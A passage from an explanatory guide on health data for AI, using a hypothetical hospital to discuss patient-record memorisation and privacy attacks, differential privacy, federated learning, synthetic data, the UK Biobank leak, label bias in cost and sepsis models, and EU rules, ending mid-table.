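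The most worrying recent evidence comes from *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The team fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifiers deliberately left in. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first suggestion from 48.6% to 54.8%, but the model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, which the team checked against the original notes. They consisted of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

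Not all of these would identify a patient. The example given for names is a doctor's signature, and HIPAA's Safe Harbor method doesn't require removing doctors' names. The team also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the source notes and found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, but 23 of them were the patient's sex, which is not on the Safe Harbor list. The other 98 sensitive details they found are more concerning, and included histories of substance use and remarks about relatives, which de-identification software isn't designed to remove.

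The model repeated training records more often when the prompt contained a longer excerpt. When the prompt contained 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training record, 2.3% of responses repeated a run of at least 30 tokens from that record. With 500 tokens, 28% did. An outsider would therefore need to have a good part of the note already, but a clinician provides that text by opening a returning patient's letter in the software. Some of the repetition was boilerplate, since 7% of responses to the long prompts repeated such a run even before fine-tuning.

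Stopping the training earlier would not have solved the problem. In a related model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Li and colleagues also found that a model trained on public medical texts retained up to 87% of the passages it had memorised after further training on exam questions. If a vendor trains a model on one hospital's notes and then adapts it for another, the adapted model may still contain information about the first hospital's patients.

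Removing duplicate notes before training does less to prevent memorisation than it seems to. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that models also memorise by piecing together similar passages, with a near-duplicate contributing up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy. They studied general language models, but hospital notes contain many near-duplicates because doctors often copy the previous day's note and change a line.

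Models trained on coded records, with no free text, have leaked much less. Such a model predicts what comes next in a patient's sequence of diagnoses, drugs and test results, so memorisation is hard to tell from sound medical prediction. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a model should suggest tuberculosis. If it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with knee pain and high blood pressure, it may be recalling a patient from its training data.

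One study tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and varied how much the attacker knew. The test raised an alarm if the model predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its attempts. This never happened when the attacker knew only a patient's age. When the attacker knew 50 codes from the record, the test raised an alarm for mental illness in 202 cases. Of these, 72% were correct, but they included only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis. A membership test on 10,000 records found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

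One flagged case was a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than falls and a short emergency visit. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts, which Tonekaboni and colleagues treat as possible memorisation. The case is ambiguous because many doctors would also consider alcohol abuse given that record.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated memorisation from medical prediction by attaching a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history before training a model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. Medical knowledge cannot predict a random label, so a model that recovers the labels better than chance must have memorised them. The model scored 0.549 on patients in its training data, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.5 on patients outside it. When the researchers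 deliberately overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients, it scored 1.000.

They also tested whether a model trained without the labels would reveal a diagnosis of depression. They prompted it with just enough of each patient's history to distinguish that history from others, and generated 20 continuations for each. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients who had the diagnosis, and in 16.8% for comparable patients outside the training data. However, the prompts held few clinical clues, and depression often came late in the record, after the point where the generated text ended, so a better attack might reveal more.

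A rough count of model weights per patient or record helps to explain the gap between these studies. Stibbe's full-scale model had 49.5 million weights, or about 217 per patient, while Li's had 800,000 per record. This ratio does not measure spare memory, because most of the weights in Li's model already held general language. Even so, a hospital that fine-tunes a large language model on a few thousand letters should expect memorisation and test for it.

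### Why rare patients are most exposed

Thousands of patients with pneumonia change a model's weights in similar ways, so none of them leaves a distinct trace. If only one patient in the training data has a disease, everything the model learns about that disease comes from her record.

Even Northmere's small sepsis model can reveal a patient it learned from. Suppose the analysts add an input that equals 1 for patients with a certain rare disease and 0 for everyone else, and only one training patient has the disease. Training shifts each weight in proportion to its input, so only her record can move the new input's weight. If that weight ends up positive, she had sepsis, and if it ends up negative, she did not. Anyone who can see the weights and knows that she was treated at Northmere can work out whether she had sepsis. The analysts can prevent this by dropping any input that is non-zero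 for only a handful of patients.

Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with an age and a diagnosis that appeared only once in the training data. Two results alarmed them, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, although both diagnosis codes already reveal the kind of condition the test was looking for. They also recommend testing patients over 85 separately, because this group made up about 5% of the data and is easier to recognise. An average score can look safe while a few people are badly exposed, so Northmere's tests should also report results for the worst-affected patients.

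### When the EU counts a model as anonymous

Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model falls outside the GDPR only if the chance of extracting training patients' personal data directly from it and the chance of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators decide case by case, using the GDPR's usual standard of reasonably likely means, and may expect more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a few employees can access.

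The developer has to prove its claim. If its documents do not show effective measures, a regulator can find that it has failed the GDPR's accountability duty. For Northmere's site in Lyon, the file would hold:

- the data protection impact assessment, or the reason for not doing one, and the data protection officer's advice;
- the steps taken to reduce identification, from choosing and trimming the records to limiting overfitting and filtering outputs;
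- evidence that the model resists attack, such as the ratio of training data to weights and reports saying who tested it, when and how, including for membership inference and reconstruction;
- the documents given to organisations that will use the model, and to patients.

The Opinion sets no threshold for passing. Stibbe's full-scale model might satisfy a regulator because it retained so little, but Li's clearly would not. Some older types of model fail without any test because they store actual patient records. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, predicts by looking up the most similar past patients.

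If the model still contains personal data, the GDPR applies to storing, sharing and using it, and a hospital that buys it should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. If the model is anonymous, its later use falls outside the GDPR even if the training was unlawful. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim anonymity, so regulators have good reason to insist on the test reports. The Opinion does not discuss the special rules for health data, so a hospital still needs the grounds for training described earlier.

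### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one patient can affect the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one patient is missing from D′. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) makes it harder to tell from the model whether a particular patient was included in the training data. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of patients.

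Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna Reyes was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. If the model was trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, and δ is ignored, nothing the insurer learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e, about 2.7. The odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. With ε = 3 the limit is 17%, and with ε = 8 it is 97%. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less, but a vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε has promised very little.

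The guarantee also depends on whether it covers each patient or each admission. If Northmere sets ε at 1 per admission, a patient with ten admissions has an ε of up to 10, and the insurer's suspicion could rise above 99%. The policy should require ε to be stated per patient.

Abadi and colleagues at Google published the usual training method in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. The computer draws a random batch of patients and works out the shift in the weights that each patient's record would cause.
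2. It clips any shift that exceeds a fixed length. With a limit of 1, a shift of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds the clipped shifts together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and moves the weights by the average.
4. It keeps a running total of the privacy lost at each step and stops when the total reaches the chosen ε.

Clipping and noise reduce accuracy because they blur what the model learns. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths in intensive care from health records, and the score of a simple model fell from 0.82 to 0.60 when ε was about 3.5. Their chest X-ray model did no better than guessing. Patients from large groups also influenced the predictions disproportionately. This is to be expected, because the method protects patients with unusual records, such as those with rare diseases, by limiting what the model learns from them.

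Differential privacy reduces accuracy less when the dataset is larger. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 193,311 chest X-rays with differential privacy at ε = 7.89, and its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, with little added discrimination by age or sex. Ziller and colleagues (2024) used much looser settings and found that differential privacy with even a very large ε could defeat reconstruction attacks on medical images with negligible loss of accuracy. They call it negligent to train on such data without differential privacy.

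That seems a sensible minimum for images, but it differs from the guarantee in the definition. A very large ε gives almost no formal protection against membership inference, so a developer that uses one is relying on evidence from the attacks people have tried so far.

Differential privacy does not hide general medical facts, even with a small ε, so it cannot prevent inferences about whole groups that also apply to members who refuse consent.

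### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model at several hospitals without collecting their records in one place. This would help the five unconnected hospitals that wanted a joint sepsis model. One round runs as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the current weights to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model for a while on its own records.
3. Each sends back its changed weights, and the records stay where they are.
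4. The coordinator averages the weights, counting larger hospitals more, and starts the next round.

If a hospital with 3,000 patients returns 0.40 for a weight and one with 1,000 patients returns 0.60, the new value is 0.45.

Dayan and colleagues (2021) did this with 20 institutions around the world. Their model used vital signs, blood results and chest X-rays to predict how much oxygen patients arriving with COVID-19 symptoms would need. Its average score across the sites was 16% higher than that of models trained at single sites, and it performed much better on patients from other hospitals. Performance was similar even when sites shared only a quarter of their weight changes. Routine use is still rare. Von Gerich and colleagues point out that partners first have to reconcile their data. If one hospital records lactate in different units from the others, averaging the weights will make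 the model worse without any obvious sign of a problem.

Shared updates can still reveal patients. Suppose a hospital trains the sepsis model on a single patient, whose score is wrong by 0.2, and sends the resulting changes to the coordinator. In the simplest form of training, each weight changes in proportion to the error times the corresponding reading, while b changes in proportion to the error alone.

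| | Temperature weight | Heart-rate weight | Lactate weight | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 7.8 | 22 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Divided by the change in b | 39.0 °C | 110 beats a minute | 4.0 mmol/L | |

The coordinator now has the patient's exact readings. If each update covered hundreds of patients, it would receive only a blend of their readings, which is much harder to separate. For larger models, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can recover a close copy of a hidden image by starting with random noise and adjusting it until it produces the same update as the image. Hatamizadeh and colleagues (2023) found that published attacks of this kind often fail under realistic hospital conditions, but they also built one that works under those conditions.

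Hospitals can use secure aggregation, in which each adds a random mask to its model update and the masks cancel out in the sum, so the coordinator sees only the total. They can also add noise for differential privacy. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (Hoang, 2025) combined noise with federated training on brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease. The best version reached 80.4% accuracy, but the loss curves are for ε values between 100 and 2,000, so the results provide little evidence about performance under strict privacy. The experiment also simulated its hospitals from one research dataset.

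A model trained jointly by several hospitals can memorise patient records, just as one trained at a single hospital can. Each hospital should therefore run its own leakage tests on the final weights before the group releases them.

### Synthetic data

A model that has learned the patterns in real records can generate synthetic ones. No row in a synthetic version of the sepsis table belongs to Anna Reyes, so a neighbour with the voter register has no row of hers to find. Synthetic records are useful for testing software, teaching analysts, or letting a company see the format of the data before it applies for the real records.

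The generating model, however, learns from real patients' records and may memorise them. The 2020 study *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* describes precautions that Northmere could copy. The researchers worked from de-identified notes and removed the rarest words, since even a remark that an accident was reported in the press might identify someone. They then tested for memorisation by having the model regenerate sentences containing rare phrases from its training notes.

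Stadler and colleagues (2022) compared synthetic data with traditional anonymisation and found that the synthetic data either failed to prevent inference about outliers or lost much of its usefulness. Both problems arise from how the generator handles unusual patients. If it reproduces the record of the only patient who had an unusual reaction to a drug, it exposes him, but if it leaves the reaction out, a model trained on the synthetic data cannot learn about it.

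When a generator is trained with differential privacy, both the formal privacy guarantee and the loss of accuracy carry over to the data it produces. The label "synthetic" on a vendor's data sheet is therefore not evidence of anonymity. The register entry should record how the generator was trained and what tests it passed, and the hospital should always validate a tool built on synthetic records against real patients.

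### Secure data environments

Northmere can also keep the records on its own system and let researchers analyse them there. In a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment, the operator approves each person and project, analysts work on a remote computer that they cannot copy data from, and staff check every file before it leaves. These environments usually follow the Five Safes, a framework developed by the UK's Office for National Statistics that covers safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs.

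Output checking catches results that look harmless but could reveal a patient's information. If a table shows that one woman in her thirties at a small clinic had HIV, a checker will remove the cell or merge it with another.

OpenSAFELY, built during the pandemic to analyse English GP records, limits access further. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and it then runs on the real records without the researchers ever seeing them. The platform's first large study, by Williamson and colleagues (2020), linked 17.3 million adults' records to 10,926 deaths from COVID-19 and measured the risk from age, deprivation and existing illness. Strict controls evidently do not prevent very large studies. According to OpenSAFELY's *Platform news*, its release system summarises each column of a results table and automates some of the common checks, and researchers can now apply to do work unrelated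 to COVID-19.

Checking a trained model is harder than checking a table, because nobody can read 49.5 million weights and tell whether they contain a patient's data. NHS England's environment kept the Foresight records in place during training, but the model itself would be an output if anyone wanted to take it elsewhere. A checker has to test the model with attacks like those of Stibbe and Tonekaboni, or keep it inside the environment and let approved users send it questions.

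### What went wrong at UK Biobank

UK Biobank shows the risk of an environment that checks people and projects but not outputs. From 2012 it let approved researchers download coded data and required them to delete the files when their projects ended. It opened an online platform in 2021 and made it the default in 2024.

In March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally published UK Biobank volunteers' data online dozens of times. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes one file with hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. One volunteer agreed to give a reporter their month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter used these to find the matching hospital record. Many leaks happened when researchers posted their code to the website GitHub, as journals often require,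 and included data with it. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports at least 80 legal notices demanding that data be removed.

UK Biobank's chief executive told participants that there was no evidence of anyone being unwillingly identified in 14 years (Collins, 2026). Even if that is true, it is weak reassurance, because a person who privately looked up a colleague would have no reason to report it. The oversight committee that later investigated UK Biobank acknowledged that hard evidence on the risk of re-identification is lacking and recommended new research.

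That same month, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, pointed out the platform's central weakness: it was seemingly running without output checks, and nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. In April an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data were on sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Hallam (2026), in *UK*, reported that one of three listings covered 500,000 people.

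The committee's report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June, explains how the data got out. The platform marked its own files as impossible to download but let researchers export their results, and nothing checked whether a "result" was a modified copy of participants' rows. In two cases, people who were not registered on a project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings, which Alibaba removed. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but it relied on other parties for many of the facts and could not independently verify all of them.

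Older downloads are a larger problem than the three listings. Before 2024, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and about 700 whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deleting it. A platform cannot protect copies downloaded before it existed. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the case that approving researchers at the start is not enough and that oversight must continue as long as they hold the data.

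UK Biobank closed the platform in April. Its notice to researchers, *UKB-RAP*, set out a gradual reopening from September, with no downloads at first, limited manual checks later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) still describes a staged reopening. Northmere could avoid the same failure by building the output check before it admits its first outside user, and by asking every past recipient of its records for proof of deletion.

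### Comparing the four measures

None of these measures replaces the others, because they protect against different people.

| Measure | Risk it removes | Cost | What the hospital must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Learning much about one patient from the model, even by attacks nobody has invented yet, if ε is small | Lower accuracy, especially with small datasets and rare diseases | That the developer chose a meaningful ε per patient and wrote the software correctly |
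| Federated learning | A central pool of records that someone could steal or reuse | Matching data formats and running computers at every site | The coordinator, unless the updates are masked, and the final model |
| Synthetic data | Looking up a real patient's row | Lost detail about unusual patients, and extra validation | That the generator did not copy anyone |
| Secure data environment | Uncontrolled copies of the records | Staff to approve projects and check outputs, and slower research | Approved users, the operator and the checkers |

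For its own sepsis model, Northmere needs little more than a secure store, a model with few weights, and no inputs that single out one patient. The joint model with four other hospitals needs federated training with masked updates, plus differential privacy if the combined dataset is large enough for the model to stay accurate despite the added noise. If the hospital lets a vendor fine-tune a language model on its letters, it should treat the weights as patient data until the vendor supplies test results on Northmere's own records, including the rarest cases. The model's entry in the register should record the privacy parameter ε, the date of the last attack test, and the number of patients the rarest input comes from.

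## When are health data good enough for AI?

Health data are good enough for AI when they suit the model's task. Northmere's ten years of records may be adequate for forecasting next winter's demand for beds but useless for an hourly sepsis warning. A blood result that staff file three hours late barely affects a yearly total, but it can delay a warning that a patient is getting worse. *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records*, a 2026 study, defines data quality as how well data meet the needs of their intended use.

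Northmere therefore has to write down how it will use the AI before anyone checks the data. "Predict sepsis" is too vague to test, but "score every adult inpatient each hour, and alert the ward nurse before a doctor has begun treatment" is specific enough to show which records matter and how late they can be entered.

### The dimensions of quality

Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, reviewed 120 studies and sorted the aspects of data quality they found into 15 dimensions in five clusters. The table places six common dimensions in those clusters, with examples mostly from the review.

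| Dimension | METRIC cluster | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Measurement process | A nurse rounds a blood pressure of 121/82 to 120/80 |
| Completeness | Measurement process | Night staff skip the breathing rate |
| Label validity | Measurement process, in part | Two radiologists outline the same tumour differently |
| Timeliness | Timeliness | Developers use 20-year-old cholesterol readings to predict heart disease today |
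| Representativeness | Representativeness | A model meant for all ages learns from records with nobody under 30 |
| Consistency | Consistency | A scan report describes an abnormal left kidney that the patient had already donated |

The fifth cluster, informativeness, covers how clearly the data convey what they describe, including problems such as duplicate rows and ambiguous notes. METRIC also lists deliberate corruption of data, which the discussion of security covers. METRIC does not specify how to measure any of the dimensions or what score is enough, so hospitals have to decide both.

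Training data can be too clean. Schwabe and colleagues point out that a model trained on readings with little random error may do badly if the readings on the ward contain much more. If Northmere's analysts delete every implausible heart rate from the training set, the model will not have been trained on the implausible readings that loose sensors produce in live use.

A large dataset can still cover some groups poorly. Records of 200,000 admissions may include thousands of people aged 20 to 40 but hardly any in that age group with sepsis, and a model trained on them could then learn to predict that young adults do not get it. Opt-outs can further reduce the number of records from some groups, as discussed under consent bias.

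Label validity fits METRIC least well. METRIC's "noisy labels" category covers labels that people apply inaccurately, but a label can also be recorded correctly and measure the wrong thing, as happened in both of the best-known failures described below.

### Why care records mislead

Hospital staff keep records to treat patients and to bill for their care. A diagnosis code partly reflects who filled in the bill and what the insurer required, so two hospitals can code the same illness differently.

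Missing entries carry information too. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient. Suppose that doctors at Northmere measured lactate in 3,000 of 10,000 admissions, and that 600 of the tested patients had sepsis, compared with 70 of the 7,000 untested patients. The sepsis rate is 20% with a test and 1% without, whatever the results were. A model trained on these records will learn that untested patients are at low risk, which is useful as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. If the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, a missing test can no longer identify low-risk patients, and the model's scores become unreliable.

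How to handle a missing value depends on why it is missing. When a health system in Massachusetts prepared its records for a sepsis model, staff replaced missing oxygen entries with "room air", presumably because nurses mainly record oxygen when a patient is receiving it. They left other missing values blank. Replacing a missing lactate result with a normal value would have hidden the doctor's judgement that the patient did not need the test.

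Codes and measurements also change over time. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until 2020, so the earliest cases are recorded as pneumonia or something vaguer. When a laboratory replaces its analyser, every potassium result can jump slightly, which can look like a change in the patients.

### When cost stood in for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted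 cost for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. In a simulated ranking that treated equally ill people alike, their share rose to 46.5%.

The software predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers such as poverty and distrust, and to how doctors treat Black patients. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Neither comparing predicted with actual costs nor checking for missing or mistyped entries would have revealed the problem.

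The team then trained three models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked as highest risk by the model trained on total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost, and 26.7% for the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the original bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

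The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. They were still working on a version for release when the study came out, so the reduction was measured in an experiment rather than in patient care.

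### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems. Hundreds of hospitals had turned on Epic's sepsis model by the time Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of it in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, and 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

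A common measure of sepsis prediction models is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, as Northmere's would from such labels. Its first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions drew partly on what doctors had already done. The Michigan team scored the model only on what it had flagged before a clinician acted. Singh did not call Epic's analysis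 wrong. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and Epic's definition did not suit use on the ward.

Other outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at all four. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

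The second version still worked differently from one hospital to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could flood a ward with alerts or produce almost none. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those settings had sepsis. The model also cannot score reliably in the first hour without a blood count, and between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model had that result. Wong and colleagues left these cases out of the accuracy figures, but a hospital should count them because the patients are just as ill.

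### Choosing Northmere's label

Northmere's analysts could get very different answers even if they avoided billing codes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version of Epic's second model against three established definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts.

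| Definition | Main purpose | Cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

Every row used the same patients and scores, yet a vendor could correctly quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85.

The Sepsis-3 definition looks like the best fit for Northmere's warning because it combines signs of failing organs with a suspected infection. But researchers usually identify suspected infections from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection the ward missed is recorded as not having sepsis. Northmere can only find these patients by having doctors read charts.

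A small random sample would not show whether the definition misses many cases. Suppose the definition labels 8,000 of the 200,000 admissions as sepsis, and doctors read 300 of the other 192,000 charts and find no missed case. By the rule of thumb used earlier for identifiers, the true rate of missed cases is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to 1,920 of them, nearly a fifth of the hospital's sepsis cases. It makes more sense to review mainly charts where a miss is likely, such as those of patients who died or moved to intensive care without ever receiving antibiotics, and to add a smaller random sample.

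Doctors disagree with one another as well, so two should read each chart separately and a third should settle the differences. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two doctors review 200 charts for sepsis and agree on 180, their observed agreement is 0.90. If each finds sepsis in 20% of charts, they would agree by chance in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A model cannot be expected to predict a label much better than two doctors can agree on it.

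Northmere should also score the model only on predictions made before clinicians acted. In Dutta's study, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

### Notes that AI has drafted

Later models may also train on the drafts that Northmere's scribe adds to the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) treats generated information as a separate state of data, which raises new questions about accuracy and provenance.

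The best evidence concerns the drafts that language models write from consultation transcripts. In a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, some of whom worked for the scribe company Tortus, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from such drafts. They found invented information in 1.47% of the sentences and rated 44% of these inventions as major. The drafts also left out 3.45% of what the transcripts contained. If inventions occurred at random, about one in four 20-sentence notes would contain at least one before the doctor corrected it.

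Doctors will catch the absurd errors but miss some of the plausible ones, such as "no fever" when nobody asked about fever, and those missed errors reach the next training set. If a vendor trains its AI on doctors' corrections, a draft that a tired doctor signs unread will also count as a correct example.

Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rare cases first and eventually produce nonsense. Hospital records should degrade more slowly, since doctors edit AI-drafted notes and laboratories keep adding real measurements. Researchers have mostly studied errors in the drafts rather than models trained on them, so it is still uncertain how much AI-drafted notes harm later medical models. Unusual patients are the most likely to be harmed early, when an AI scribe replaces their odd phrasing or rare symptom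 with a standard sentence.

Northmere can prepare cheaply. The record system should mark every passage that software drafted and keep the doctor's edits. Any model that reads notes should be tested on notes written before the scribe was introduced, or on notes that staff have checked against the audio. Staff would have to check the notes within weeks if the hospital deletes recordings quickly, as it should for privacy.

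### What the AI Act and STANDING Together ask for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The rules cover training data, validation data (used to tune the model) and test data (used to judge the finished version). All three must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the people and setting the system is for, so a developer selling in Lyon could not rely on data from Ohio without showing that the data suit Lyon's patients and clinics.

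Developers must document where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they assume the data measure. The duty to document assumptions would have required the maker of the cost-based software to state that it used spending as a measure of illness. Developers must also look for gaps and biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when sepsis alerts prompt blood cultures or AI scribes write the notes.

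The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, postponing the deadline for most AI-enabled medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list, with a deadline of 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the European Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but governments and Parliament refused.

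Article 10 may never apply to a sepsis model that Northmere builds and uses only on its own wards, because EU device law lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without an outside assessment. Selling the model to other hospitals would end that exemption. Waiting until then to collect the evidence would be risky, since nobody can reconstruct in 2028 how a team labelled charts in 2026.

The STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary and apply in any country. More than 350 people from 58 countries helped write them, and the final version came out in December 2024. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who publish datasets. They should document details such as who is in the data, who is missing, how staff recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and any known biases. The other 11 are for people who use the data. They should name in advance the groups that an AI tool might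 harm, test its performance in each, and report the limits they find and any steps they took to address them.

Users following these recommendations would have compared groups, so they would probably have found the flaw in the cost-based software sooner than users following Article 10's general wording. But a comparison helps only if it measures illness, because the software passed when the researchers compared costs.

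### When privacy and quality conflict

Protecting patients' privacy can make their data worse. I-MED shifted the dates on its reports, and Northmere might do the same before sharing its sepsis table. If it moves all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, analysts keep the intervals between events but lose the seasons, which they would also lose under Safe Harbor. They also can't tell whether a lactate result came before or after the laboratory changed its analyser, unless Northmere adds a column recording which analyser made each reading.

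Rare values are harder to keep. Dropping any input that only a handful of patients have, as recommended in the discussion of leakage, may cause a model to underestimate the danger to someone with a rare immune disorder. No setting gives that patient both full privacy protection and a well-fitted score. The hospital can at least list the conditions the model does not account for and tell nurses to rely on their ordinary checks for patients who have them.

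Checking for bias requires sensitive attributes, such as race, that a cautious hospital would rather not use. Obermeyer's team found racial bias in cost-based software that did not use race as an input. They could do so only because the hospital's records included patients' self-reported race, and deleting that field would have hidden the bias without reducing it.

Under *Article 4a*, added to the EU's AI Act in July, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The legal basis now also covers organisations that use such systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, so a hospital can check for bias itself. Data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January to keep the test of strict necessity, the National Law Review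 reported. In Lyon, the permission may be of little use for ethnicity, since French hospitals rarely record it and analysts would have to use weaker substitutes such as country of birth. In Ohio, a table de-identified under Safe Harbor can keep both race and sex.

Northmere's policy can settle most of these conflicts with three rules:

1. Staff check quality on the full records, inside the hospital's own store, before they remove anything.
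2. Analysts train the same model on the full and the stripped versions and compare the results, overall and for the worst-served group. If the loss exceeds a margin that the committee set beforehand, outside researchers work on the full records in a secure data environment and no weaker copy leaves.
3. Sensitive attributes sit in a separate table. One person outside the model team joins them to the scores for each audit and hands back only the results by group.

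If a group is so small that its result could expose individual patients, the auditor can pool several years of data or report that the numbers are too small to judge.

### An acceptance test for a dataset

The same dataset should face different thresholds for different uses. The figures below are starting points for Northmere's clinicians to argue over.

| Check | Hourly sepsis warning | Yearly bed forecast |
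|---|---|---|
| Time of entry against the device's own log | 95% within 15 minutes | Correct day |
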